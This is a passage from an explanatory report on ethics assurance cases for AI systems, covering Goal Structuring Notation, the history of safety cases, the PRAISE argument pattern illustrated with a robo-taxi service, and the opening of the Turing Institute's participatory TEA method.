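# Structured arguments for the ethical acceptability of AI systems

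## What an assurance case is and how ethics came into it

An ethics assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is ethically acceptable in a stated use. The form comes from safety engineering. Engineers write an assurance case to show that a system has a particular property in a particular setting, and they call it a safety case when that property is safety. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must produce a safety case, and a regulator who finds serious faults in it can forbid the operation. AI researchers propose that developers or operators use the same form to argue that a system is fair, for instance, or that its use is ethically acceptable overall.

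On the usual definition, an assurance case is a convincing argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". This definition appears in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The argument applies only to that application and environment, so a case for a tool in one hospital does not carry over to another, where the patients and staff differ.

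### The parts of the argument

An assurance case starts with one overall claim, the top claim, and supports it with smaller claims. Some of these need support of their own, and the chain ends in evidence such as test reports or records. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation* says that engineers used to write assurance cases in ordinary prose, which was often unclear and hard to follow. York had a stake in that judgment, since its researchers devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to replace the prose. GSN shows an assurance case as a diagram of boxes and arrows. It dates from the early 1990s and owes much to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument.

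In a hypothetical assurance case, a hospital wants to use a tool that allocates outpatient appointments, and its managers claim that the tool treats patients fairly.

| Part | GSN name and symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Goal (rectangle) | The tool treats patients fairly when it allocates outpatient appointments at this hospital. |
| Context | Context (rounded box) | "Fairly" means that equally urgent patients wait equally long, whatever their age, sex, ethnicity or first language. |
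| Strategy | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument over the points at which unfairness could enter: ranking, booking and the correction of mistakes. |
| Assumption | Assumption (oval marked A) | Referring doctors grade urgency without bias. |
| Sub-claim on ranking | Goal | Average waits for patients with the same urgency grade differ by no more than three days between groups. |
| Sub-claim on booking | Goal | Patients who book by telephone wait no longer than patients who book online. |
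| Sub-claim on mistakes | Goal | Staff correct a wrong booking within two working days of a complaint. |
| Evidence | Solution (circle) | Waiting times over six months; results of a telephone trial; the complaints log. |

Each goal has to be a full sentence that can be true or false, so "fairness" or "bias testing" cannot be a goal. A solution only refers to an item of evidence and makes no claim, so the author must state in a goal what that evidence is supposed to show. The strategy explains why the sub-claims support the claim above them. Context applies to everything beneath it, so once the managers have defined "fairly" at the top, they cannot switch to a more convenient meaning further down. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. GSN also has a symbol for a justification, an oval marked J, in which the managers might explain why they chose a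 margin of three days.

Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A hollow diamond under a box means the author has not yet developed that part of the argument. The main rival notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), serves much the same purpose, and its three elements correspond roughly to GSN's goals, strategies and solutions.

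Much of the ethical judgement in the booking example is in the context box, which uses one idea of fairness, equal waits for equal urgency. A patients' group might argue that people whom the hospital has served badly in the past should now wait less. GSN gives the managers a visible place to record their choice, where critics can challenge it, but it doesn't help them choose.

### Why the argument is not a proof

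An author who draws arrows from a goal to three sub-goals asserts that if all three sub-goals are true, the goal is too. That assertion may be wrong. SCSC states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and leaves the reader to judge whether the support is adequate.

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, treat an assurance case as a set of defeasible reasons for believing a claim. Logicians call reasons defeasible if they are good reasons for a conclusion that new information could still overturn. A mathematical proof is different because its conclusion follows validly from its premises, so no further fact can undo it.

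The argument in the booking example could fail in several places. If the hospital discovers that its six months of records omit patients who gave up waiting and went elsewhere, the evidence no longer supports the sub-claim about ranking. If the tool keeps offering early-morning appointments to patients from outlying villages, who have no bus at that hour, all three sub-claims may still be true, but they don't cover this kind of unfairness, so the step from them to the top claim is too weak. The assumption could also be wrong. If an audit shows that doctors grade women's pain as less urgent than men's, the tool can give equal waits for equal grades and still treat women unfairly. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a defeater.

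An assurance case therefore has to change as its authors learn more. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation requires operators to review their safety cases periodically and to write them for each stage of a plant's life, from design to decommissioning (*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022).

### Patterns and cases

An argument pattern is a reusable template that fixes the claims and their order and leaves blanks for the details of a particular system. An author could turn the booking example into a pattern with the goal "{system} treats {affected people} fairly in {use}", keep the strategy and the three sub-goals beneath it, and offer the template to a housing office or a university admissions team. GSN has symbols for blanks, optional branches, choices between branches, and branches that the user should repeat as needed, perhaps once for each group of patients.

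A pattern becomes a case only when someone fills in every blank and supplies the evidence. SCSC asks whoever writes a pattern to describe when it applies and what work remains after it has been applied. A pattern alone gives no reason to believe that any actual system is fair, because it contains no facts about one. A published diagram in the ethics assurance literature may be a pattern with an invented illustration, such as the hypothetical robo-taxi service that Porter and colleagues use for theirs.

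### How safety cases spread

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). In August 1965, the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* (UK Parliament, 1965) consolidated earlier legislation that confined reactors to licensed sites. Today, a standard condition of a nuclear site licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case.

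The approach accompanied a change in the style of regulation. A prescriptive rule specifies what the operator must do, while a goal-setting rule specifies the result and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) gives an example of each from British factory law. The Power Press Regulations of 1965 required an appointed person to inspect and test every safety device on a press after its tools had been set and before anyone used it. The Factories Act of 1961 required only that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", without specifying which parts were dangerous or how to fence them. Goal-setting rules therefore already existed by 1961. The safety case added a requirement that the operator argue, in writing and in advance, that it had met the goal.

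The reasons for the change were that an operator knows its own installation better than any inspector can, and that detailed rules soon fall behind the technology in a fast-moving industry. Operators are still bound by detailed rules, however. Under the regime that Wilkinson describes, an operator writes its own rules into the safety case, and once the regulator has accepted the case, it is an offence to run the installation any other way.

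Disasters led other industries to adopt the method. After the explosions at Flixborough in England in 1974, which killed 28 people, and the chemical accident at Seveso in Italy in 1976, Britain began in 1984 to require written safety reports from plants that handled dangerous substances. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, endorsed safety cases, and the government required them for offshore installations in regulations that took effect on 31 May 1993. Each operator had to show that its safety management was adequate and that it had reduced the risk of a major accident to the lowest level "reasonably practicable", a standard under which a greater risk calls for greater expense. Railways and defence also adopted safety cases, as did high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of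 2017.

Cullen thought a safety case should above all assure the operators themselves that they had dealt with safety systematically, and that satisfying the regulator should come second (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*). Some operators did learn from preparing their cases. Wilkinson describes one that discovered, while preparing its case, that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves. It spent about £6 million fixing this.

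Evidence for the industry as a whole is harder to interpret. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reviewed its own regime in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). It reported signs of a substantial fall in risk and estimated the cost to industry at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. But only nine of the 21 companies it surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the others pointed mainly to Cullen's report, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the safety case from that of the disaster and the inquiry. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that industries adopt it because it looks sensible rather than because conclusive evidence shows it works, and that it can become a paperwork exercise.

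### Why ethics was added

Public and private bodies published well over 80 major sets of ethical principles for AI between 2014 and 2019, according to a count that Porter and colleagues cite. These included the Asilomar Principles of 2017, the Montréal Declaration of 2018 and the 2019 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Reviewers who compared the documents found much the same values in them, including transparency, justice, privacy, responsibility and the avoidance of harm.

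People agreed on values but still had to work out how to apply them. A hospital committed to justice, for example, has to decide what would count as evidence that its booking tool is just. Porter and colleagues consider much of the government-level writing abstract, with no clear path to implementation. Meanwhile, engineers and auditors produced tools such as fairness metrics, impact assessments and model cards (short standard descriptions of a trained model), but each typically deals with one requirement.

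Real decisions involve several of the requirements at once. Suppose the booking tool predicts which patients will miss their appointments and gives the same slots to other patients. The clinic treats more people, but when both patients turn up, one has to wait, and the patients the tool expects to be absent may be disproportionately poor. A fairness metric can measure that burden, but deciding whether the extra appointments justify it requires an argument that weighs benefit and harm together.

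Assurance cases looked suited to this because they use different kinds of evidence to support one claim, and they set out the reasoning so that people outside engineering can follow and dispute it. Proponents expect these advantages, but success in safety engineering would not by itself show that they hold for ethics. A reactor's safety case can draw on decades of agreed engineering practice about what counts as a hazard, while the managers in the booking example have no comparable agreement about what counts as fair.

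To organise the ethical claims, several authors turned to medicine. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles for doctors and medical researchers:

- respect for autonomy, which concerns people's capacity to live and act by their own reasons;
- beneficence, or doing good;
- non-maleficence, or not doing harm;
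- justice, which concerns the fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs.

Beauchamp and Childress gave none of their four principles automatic priority over the others. When a patient refuses a treatment that would save her life, beneficence and autonomy conflict, and the doctor has to weigh them for that particular case.

Readers of the AI lists noticed that many entries fell under these four principles. Porter and colleagues place safety, security and privacy under non-maleficence, consent and dignity under autonomy, sustainability under beneficence, and equity under justice. They also hope that principles medical professionals have found usable will suit engineers and others without philosophical training. The fit is imperfect, since non-discrimination belongs under both justice and non-maleficence, and transparency and trust do not clearly belong under any of the four. Autonomy also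 changes meaning, from protection against overbearing doctors to protection against machines that act with growing independence. Principles as broad as "do good" and "do no harm" would cover many values anyway, so the overlap is better evidence that the four principles are a convenient way to classify values than that they are the right ethical foundation for AI.

Researchers disagree about how to use such principles. Porter and colleagues combine all four, supported by transparency, in a single argument pattern called PRAISE, whose top claim is that the use of a system is ethically acceptable overall. In Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), a method and open-source platform led by the Alan Turing Institute, project teams work with the people affected to build an argument for one ethical goal at a time. Other researchers want to turn ethical principles into rules precise enough for a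 computer to check whether a system obeys them. Critics doubt that a structured argument can establish ethical acceptability at all, and some fear that it will make a questionable system look respectable.

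## One template built on justice, benefit, harm and autonomy

In PRAISE, short for "principles-based ethics assurance", Porter and colleagues fix the structure of the argument in advance. They want the people a system affects to help complete the argument and check the result, and they accept that this may change the structure itself. In their example, driverless taxis would carry passengers from a city's main railway station to addresses inside an area five miles wide. The operator might write the case and submit it to the council deciding whether to license the service.

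### The top claim

The operator's top claim would be that, for the intended purpose, the use of the robo-taxis will be ethically acceptable in the intended context. Five context boxes specify what this claim means. Four describe the service: its purpose, the trips people will make, the vehicle and its degree of independence, and the setting, including the local population and the usual flow of traffic and pedestrians. The setting also has limits, which engineers call the operational design domain and which can cover geography, weather and time of day. The operator therefore needs a new argument if it later wants to run the taxis in snow or send them to the airport.

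The claim concerns the use of the system rather than its design, because a claim about use covers both misuse and unethical design. For example, people can misuse a well-designed car, and careful passengers cannot make up for a car whose makers built it unethically.

The fifth box defines the use of a system as "ethically acceptable" if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it" in the intended context. A robo-taxi service that obeys the law and leaves most residents better off may still be unacceptable, because one group may have good grounds to object. Porter and colleagues say this threshold is higher than that of much proposed regulation. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* suggests that the framework could be a "gold standard", though the developers are describing their own work.

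### What counts as a reasonable objection

Someone will object to almost any new service, so requiring everyone's actual consent would give each objector a veto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), such a rule would let any resident stop everyone else from driving in her town. Porter and colleagues therefore ask whether an objection would be reasonable, not whether anyone has made it. A petition against the robo-taxis does not by itself refute the operator's claim. A lack of objections does not support the claim either, because people with a good objection may not have heard of the plan.

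The idea of reasonable rejection comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon belongs to the social contract tradition, in which philosophers justify rules by asking what free and equal people would agree to, but he asked which rules nobody could reasonably reject. He assumed that people want more than their own advantage, and that each seeks rules that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject.

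To judge an objection, Scanlon compares the burden on the person who makes it with the burdens others would bear under the alternatives. Suppose a taxi driver objects to robo-taxis because he will lose his living, and a passenger replies that without them she will wait five minutes longer for a cab. The driver has the stronger complaint, even if ten thousand passengers face the same wait, because Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time rather than adding them up. Porter and colleagues apply his idea more loosely, to groups of stakeholders rather than individuals.

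They also considered John Rawls's veil of ignorance, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked people to choose the rules of a society while imagining they do not know their place in it, so that nobody can favour themselves. In the robo-taxi example, people would have to decide about the service without knowing whether they were passengers, residents or taxi drivers.

The answer depends on what they may assume about the odds. Rawls supposed that they know nothing about the odds and concluded that they would choose the arrangement whose worst position is better than that of any other. The economist John Harsanyi supposed that they know what share of the population holds each position and concluded that they would choose the arrangement with the highest expected benefit.

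In a hypothetical city of 100,000 people, robo-taxis would give 1 point to everyone except 500 taxi drivers, who would each lose 100 points. Harsanyi's participants have a 99.5% chance of gaining 1 point and a 0.5% chance of losing 100. Their expected gain is 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.495 points, so they approve the service. Rawls's participants look at the drivers, who would be 100 points worse off than without the service, and refuse unless somebody compensates the drivers.

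Porter and colleagues prefer Scanlon's method to the veil of ignorance because they think it is more realistic. They concede that both rest on a fiction, since nobody lives behind a veil and people do not always act from moral motives. But they think it is easier to hold everyone at a meeting to a shared aim of finding an acceptable outcome than to expect a taxi driver there to reason as though he might not be a taxi driver. A chairperson can challenge a company that argues only from its own profits, but cannot check whether its director is really ignoring his own position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason to doubt the veil's usefulness here: not knowing one's own social position is very different from the uncertainties of a real decision about risk, such as how often a car will fail to detect a cyclist.

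Using Scanlon's account still leaves much to judgement, because he offers no formula for reasonableness. An operator and a group of taxi drivers could sincerely share the aim and still disagree about whether six months of retraining makes up for a lost trade.

### Why justice sits directly under the top claim

The argument consists of self-contained modules with their own goals. Only the justice module directly supports the top claim. Its goal is to show that benefits, tolerable residual risks and tolerable constraints on autonomy are distributed equitably across everyone affected. The benefit, harm and autonomy modules support the justice module, and a transparency module supports all the others. A separate module gives reasons for choosing these principles. Porter and colleagues present the principles as a promising way to pursue ethical AI, but do not claim that they are necessary for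 it or guarantee it.

Justice has this position because of how the authors define acceptability. Whether taxi drivers can reasonably reject the service depends on what they gain and lose compared with other people, which a total of benefits or harms does not show.

Comparing total expected harm can even favour the less fair option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone who wants only to minimise expected deaths must therefore put the single person in extreme danger, although that person has an obvious complaint.

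Unlike Beauchamp and Childress, Porter and colleagues give priority to one principle, justice, which they call "first among equals". Their pattern still allows benefits to justify harms, but the operator has to show who benefits and who is harmed.

"Equitable" here describes a distribution that takes account of existing injustices and inequalities between groups and treats people fairly in light of them, so it need not be equal. An operator might therefore owe more to a neighbourhood with no bus service than to one with three tram lines, even if both have the same number of residents.

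A reader of a GSN diagram sees justice first. The operator would work in the opposite order, starting with benefits, then harms, then autonomy, and leaving justice until last, because it cannot assess how things are distributed until it knows what they are.

### Benefits

The operator starts by identifying who could benefit. Porter and colleagues list passengers, who may travel more easily and cheaply; other people in the area, such as pedestrians and residents, who may get safer streets and cleaner air; workers, who may earn wages by helping to build and run the vehicles; the manufacturer and the operator, which may make money; and the city council, which may save money.

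For each benefit to each group, the operator has to support four claims:

- **Kind:** it has classified the benefit correctly, for instance as a safety, financial or environmental one.
- **Likelihood:** it has estimated from evidence how likely the benefit is.
- **Impact:** it has established how much the benefit matters to that group.
- **Monitoring:** somebody will keep checking that the group still receives the benefit for as long as the service runs.

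If the operator says the taxis will make streets safer for pedestrians, it might use injury figures from a trial on similar streets to support its estimate of how likely that benefit is. The operator would have to keep collecting those figures once the service begins, because a software update or a new cycle lane could change them.

Impact is harder to establish. The authors say that how to measure it is an open question, and they suggest consulting the people affected. A £2 lower fare may matter little to a business traveller but a great deal to a hospital cleaner who finishes work after the last bus, and the operator will not learn this from its sales records.

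Safety engineers can often assume that a system is worth having and ask only whether it is safe. Because developers usually justify AI by the good it will do, Porter and colleagues want them to defend that benefit too. They quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". For instance, the operator cannot count cleaner air as a benefit if most of its passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a tram.

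### Harms

The goal of the harm module is that the service does not cause unjustified harm. The operator could not truthfully claim that the service causes no risk, because all driving causes some. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm could be and still violate a person's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if every increase in risk violated people's rights, nobody could drive in a town where other people live.

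Porter and colleagues say a risk may be justified if it is small and improbable, if the people who bear it also benefit, or if the benefits in the situation override it. For example, a surgeon can justifiably perform a dangerous operation on a patient who urgently needs it, and a careful driver can justifiably drive to the shops.

The groups are much the same as before, but taxi drivers now join the pedestrians and residents. A crash is the most familiar danger, and engineers have established methods for analysing it. The authors add several kinds of harm that safety engineers have traditionally left aside:

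- anxiety among passengers or pedestrians;
- invasion of privacy, because the cars' cameras film people inside and outside;
- biased performance, if the developers trained the software on people unlike those who live in the city;
- economic exclusion;
- exploitation of workers in the supply chain;
- environmental damage from materials, training and use;
- financial, legal and reputational damage to the companies.

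The operator must again identify the kind and likelihood of each hazard, but it assesses severity instead of impact. It must also show that somebody will control the hazard throughout the life of the service. The cameras, for example, are almost certain to film passers-by. The severity might depend on how long the operator keeps the footage and who can see it, and the operator might respond by blurring faces and deleting footage after a day. The residual risk is whatever danger remains, such as a thief copying the footage before it is deleted. The operator would also need to keep checking that staff delete the footage on time.

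Porter and colleagues deal with bias in this module, even though discrimination can occur without causing harm. They do so partly because it is practical and partly because discrimination is plausibly always a possible source of harm. If a car recognises wheelchair users less reliably than other pedestrians, engineers can investigate this alongside the car's other failures to recognise people. The operator returns to fairness in the justice module.

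### Autonomy

A service can restrict people's control over their own lives without injuring them or costing them money. The operator therefore has to argue separately that the robo-taxis do not unduly constrain anyone's autonomy. This argument covers people near the vehicles, including passengers, other road users, pedestrians and residents, as well as workers directly affected by production or deployment.

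Porter and colleagues divide the subject into rational control, which covers people's beliefs and choices, and physical control over the machine. Four of the claims below concern rational control, and the last concerns physical control.

| The operator must show that | A breach in the robo-taxi example |
|---|---|
| The system does not unduly nudge or coerce people | The car suggests destinations to tourists according to which restaurants pay the operator |
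| It does not deceive or misinform them | The app shows a waiting time of four minutes when the operator expects ten |
| It responds to the reasons that matter to them | The car stops at night to pick up a drunken stag party when a lone passenger is inside |
| They can give informed consent | Passengers cannot find out that the car records their conversations |
| They can stop or avoid the system if it goes wrong | The emergency button is out of reach of a passenger in a wheelchair |

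The authors use their own example of the stag party to explain "reasons-responsiveness", an idea from the philosophy of responsibility. A system is reasons-responsive in their sense if it reacts to the features of the world that the people affected would want it to react to. An efficient routing program might treat the stag party as just four more fares, but the passenger sees a threat, and the program ought to take that into account.

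The members of the stag party might reply that they need a lift too. Porter and colleagues recognise that different groups may care about different features, but they leave this conflict to further work, with the guiding assumption that people's views should be as well reasoned as possible. They say the operator should consult people while designing the concept, to learn which features matter to them, and again before deployment, to learn what information they need to give consent.

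Consent is easier to obtain from passengers than from pedestrians. A passenger can read the terms and take a bus instead, but a pedestrian can avoid the robo-taxis only by avoiding the streets. Where people cannot consent for themselves, the authors think it seems acceptable for a trusted and trustworthy regulator to consent for them. This is workable, but it gives individual pedestrians no choice, so their protection depends on how well the regulator represents them.

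Physical control also requires that people have enough time, knowledge and skill to intervene, and that they can reach the controls. A passenger who is reading when the car suddenly returns control to her has none of these, and others may blame her for a crash she could hardly have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs an impact. Porter and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the taxi to stop safely before handing control to the passenger or a remote operator.

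They do not settle what makes a constraint "undue". Few people would object to a warning that nudges passengers to fasten their seat belts. The operator would have to explain why its restaurant suggestions are different.

### Transparency

A council needs information to judge any of these claims. Porter and colleagues distinguish between "machine transparency", which concerns how the system works and why it produces a particular output, and "assurance transparency", which concerns the decisions people made while building, testing and approving it.

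Assurance transparency and machine transparency overlap in practice. Suppose the taxis often fail to hand over control properly at certain places. An investigator would need to know whether someone had altered the training data, and why (assurance transparency), and would also need access to the altered data (machine transparency).

The authors take their standard for good information from the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 described four maxims that people follow when they cooperate in conversation:

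- **Quantity:** give the right amount of information.
- **Quality:** be truthful.
- **Relevance:** give information that bears on the matter at hand.
- **Manner:** communicate in a way that the other person can understand.

The maxims apply to the machine's messages as well as to the company's reports. If heavy rain is degrading a robo-taxi's sensor readings, the car might warn a remote operator that it will make an emergency stop unless the readings stop getting worse or a human takes over. Engineers call this a counterfactual explanation because it states what would have to change for the outcome to change. It gives the operator enough information to act on, whereas a full sensor log would contain too much and "system error" too little.

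Grice was describing speakers who want to help each other. A company trying to win a licence may have other motives and could hide an awkward test result in thousands of accurate pages. Porter and colleagues recognise that too much information can distract people from a developer's bad intentions. They add that a company can use information about its customers to manipulate them, and that openness can weaken security. For these reasons they make transparency a supporting principle, valuable when it helps to put the other four principles into effect. They admit they do not yet know how to establish the "right amount" of information.

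### The three matrices

The benefit, harm and autonomy modules each end in a table: a benefits matrix, a residual risk matrix and a human autonomy matrix. Porter and colleagues describe these matrices but don't fill them in. The table below has one column for each matrix and covers three groups. It draws on the authors' examples, but the details and ratings are invented.

| Group | Benefits | Residual risks | Remaining constraints on autonomy |
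|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier, cheaper travel (likely; high impact) | Injury in a crash (unlikely; severe). Misuse of recordings (unlikely; severity disputed) | They cannot steer, but they can stop the car and choose other transport |
| Pedestrians | Slightly safer crossings (likely; low impact) | Injury in a crash (unlikely; severe). Filming in the street (almost certain; severity disputed) | They cannot opt out; a regulator consents for them |
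| Taxi drivers | None identified | Loss of income or work (likely; severe) | They must share the road with the cars; a regulator consents for them |

The council can see the problem by reading across the rows. Passengers receive most of the benefit, while taxi drivers bear a severe risk and receive no benefit. Porter and colleagues also name taxi drivers among the people who bear risk but not among those who benefit. Each column might still look satisfactory by itself, because the service has real benefits, the operator has reduced the physical dangers, and most constraints on autonomy are mild.

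### From the matrices to a decision

In one branch of the justice module, the operator carries forward its separate conclusions about benefit, harm and autonomy. In the other, it combines the three matrices and considers the distribution as a whole. It must remove problematic combinations of roles, check that the service does not entrench existing inequalities, and agree on the remaining distribution with the people affected.

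The check on roles comes from Hansson's work on the ethics of risk. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) classifies people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make the decision. One person can have several roles, and some combinations are ethically problematic. Hansson proposes that analysts identify these combinations and then examine each individual's balance of risk and benefit, the overall distribution of risks and benefits, people's rights, and power.

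This rests on a view about when one person may expose another to risk. On this view, everyone has a right not to bear risks that others create, but the right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable social system that works to the exposed person's advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two motorists who endanger each other but both get to drive. There is no such exchange for a taxi driver who loses his work to the robo-taxis and gains nothing from them.

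Porter and colleagues turn the idea into three requirements. No group may bear risk without receiving any benefit. Any group that bears risk and receives only a minimal benefit must be compensated. And nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. The operator should already have dealt with this last requirement, but may need to reconsider it in doubtful cases.

In the table, taxi drivers bear only risk, so the operator must change something. It could offer them retraining, money or jobs as remote operators. A voucher for free rides would technically be a benefit, but such a minimal one that the operator would still owe them compensation. Pedestrians are in a similar position because their small gain in safety comes with constant filming. The operator might pay for better crossings or compensate them in another way. If the operator cannot remove a problematic combination,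 the authors' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system as described.

Porter and colleagues made an important change to Hansson's scheme by leaving decision-makers out of their combinations of roles, which cover only people who benefit, bear risk or have their autonomy at stake. In the example, the council approves the robo-taxis and saves money from them, while pedestrians bear much of the danger. Porter and colleagues' check on roles does not directly identify that conflict of interest. An earlier version of Hansson's method, summarised in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, includes the question of how far the people exposed to a risk decide on it themselves. In PRAISE, the operator considers consent in the autonomy module, and questions of power come up again in the final discussion.

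Next, the operator considers whether the service would reinforce existing inequalities. The check on roles can miss these because it treats each group as a whole. Passengers may benefit greatly overall even though those with disabilities cannot get into the cars. A service that is convenient for passengers might also make residents with low incomes travel further to find affordable transport. To find such effects, the operator needs to study who lives in the area and what they already lack. It may then have to change the vehicle, the streets or the terms of the service.

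Finally, a team from several disciplines discusses the revised matrices with the affected groups, or with representatives those groups trust, using a procedure called reflective equilibrium. Rawls used it to work out principles of justice by adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fitted together. Porter and colleagues use it more narrowly, to decide how one system should distribute its benefits, risks and constraints. Participants move back and forth between ethical principles, their intuitions about what is wrong, and technical, financial and legal facts. They may draw on principles beyond the four in the template.

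Suppose parents object to the cars filming children outside a school. Someone proposes the principle that nobody should lose privacy for a service they do not use. An engineer explains that without cameras the cars could not detect the children, so the principle would make the children less safe. The participants revise it to permit filming only where safety requires it. They notice that the operator had planned to sell its street images to a mapping company, which the revised principle forbids. The operator calculates that it would have to raise fares by 3% to replace the income, and passengers' representatives say whether they can accept this. If they cannot, the participants have to make another adjustment.

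The process ends when everyone can endorse the distribution without an unpalatable compromise or a further change. For the robo-taxis, the authors imagine that agreement might depend on several conditions:

- The council publishes measurements of air quality and reconsiders the service if the air falls below an agreed standard.
- Designers modify the service area for vulnerable passengers and pedestrians.
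- Residents take part in further consultation, to ensure that the service does not unduly steer their daily behaviour.
- The developer and the operator guarantee passengers' privacy.
- Taxi drivers receive adequate compensation, perhaps through retraining or new jobs.

A wealthy company could dominate such a meeting by refusing every proposal that reduces its profits. Porter and colleagues therefore want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on what participants could justify to everyone affected. Without these safeguards, they say, the justice argument could become a forum for dominant interests.

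Agreement at the meeting is evidence for the top claim that nobody could reasonably object, but does not prove it. Taxi drivers with no savings might accept a poor offer that they could reasonably reject, because they fear getting nothing. An operator might refuse a fair settlement because it wants a higher profit. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the participants understood the proposal and how freely they could refuse it. Whether any such procedure can settle trade-offs between values is disputed.

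### What the authors leave open

Porter and colleagues regard measurement as the main practical limitation of their model. They have no settled methods for measuring non-financial benefits, non-physical harms or constraints on autonomy, and no agreed thresholds for how much residual risk or constraint people should tolerate.

An operator can compare injuries per million miles with the record of human drivers, but there is no equivalent unit for the unease of walking past a car that films everyone. If the operator rates this harm as minor and residents rate it as severe, the pattern contains no rule for deciding between them. It may also be difficult to compare this unease with life before the service, because there may be no record of how anxious or closely watched people felt. The authors respond that an operator can enter such uncertainty in the matrices and that participants can consider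 it when they discuss the distribution. This keeps the uncertainty visible, but participants must still judge it without help from the earlier parts of the argument.

The authors also do not explain how to carry out the analysis at each stage, or distinguish the safety of a single car from its effect on traffic as a whole. They exclude moral and legal responsibility for accidents because they think it needs its own argument, which others could later connect to PRAISE. They intended worked examples to be the next stage of research, and York researchers have since tried the pattern on Dora, a voice agent that talks to patients.

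Porter and colleagues also don't settle who counts as affected. Passengers and people near the vehicles clearly do. Others who might count include people in the supply chain, such as miners who dig up the minerals, factory workers who make the computer chips and people who label images so that the cars can learn to recognise pedestrians. People who will live in the city in ten years might count too, as might future generations who may suffer from environmental damage the service contributes to.

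The choice of whom to include in the matrices can determine the result. Suppose that miners in another country face dangerous conditions and gain very little from the production of the cars. If the operator includes them, it must compensate them or improve their position. If it can do neither, Porter and colleagues' working assumption forbids deployment. If the operator leaves the miners out, the same service may pass every check. Porter and colleagues recognise the temptation to restrict the argument's scope to keep it manageable, and warn that this can become "a form of wilful myopia". They do not say how an operator should set the scope.

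## Arguments built with the people affected, one ethical goal at a time

Porter and colleagues wrote the main claims of PRAISE before knowing which system they would be applied to. In the method Burr and Leslie (2021) propose in *Ethical Assurance*, a project team instead picks an ethical goal, such as fairness, and works out with the people affected what that goal requires in their setting. The Alan Turing Institute, where Burr and Leslie worked, developed the method into TEA.

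### Why the people affected should help choose the claims

Burr and Leslie regard ethical principles as starting points for deliberation. Respect for autonomy is a reason to act in a certain way, but other reasons can outweigh it, and the principle alone does not specify what to do. They compare a chatbot that helps educate children with one that helps assess people with mental health disorders. A mental health professional may have to restrict a severely ill patient's freedom, but can still respect her autonomy in how he cares for her. The children's chatbot raises different questions, such as whether it leaves pupils room to think for themselves. The role of explainability also depends on the person affected. An adult choosing a cancer treatment needs an explanation that lets her give informed consent, but a patient who lacks the capacity to decide cannot use one in this way.

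Experts might work out such differences by themselves, but they would still need facts that only the people affected can supply, especially what those people want from the system. In the workshops behind the Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance*, a guide to assuring digital mental health technologies such as therapy apps, participants questioned how well any definition of a "good" outcome could reflect the subjective nature of mental health. Most people agree that chronic stress and suicide are bad, but they differ over what recovery means. A patient might understand the treatments for her depression and decline them all because she considers the condition part of who she is. If developers count only lower symptom scores as success, their app may serve users who share that aim and fail the others, and more accuracy tests will not reveal the problem.

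It also matters when developers consult the people affected, because they make some ethical choices before they have a system to test. Burr and Leslie give the example of a model that predicts which children are "at risk". Nobody can measure that directly, so the developers might train the model to predict whether social workers will take a child into care within six months of a visit. Parents might object that social workers remove children more readily in poor neighbourhoods, in which case the model would learn to repeat that pattern. It is much easier for the developers to act on this objection while they are still defining the problem than after they have collected data and trained a model.

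Burr and Leslie also expect people who take part to trust the resulting system more, because they will recognise their own values in the argument or at least understand the trade-offs. But participation can also correct a team's mistakes about what fairness requires, which is a stronger reason for it because people can trust an unfair system.

### From a project's lifecycle to an argument

To help teams find the points at which ethical choices arise, Burr and Leslie divide a project into three phases.

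| Phase | Stages | Example of an ethical choice |
|---|---|---|
| Project design | Planning the project; formulating the problem; obtaining data; analysing data | Whether the problem calls for AI at all |
| Model development | Preparing data; choosing, training and testing a model; reporting on it | How to group people by gender or ethnicity |
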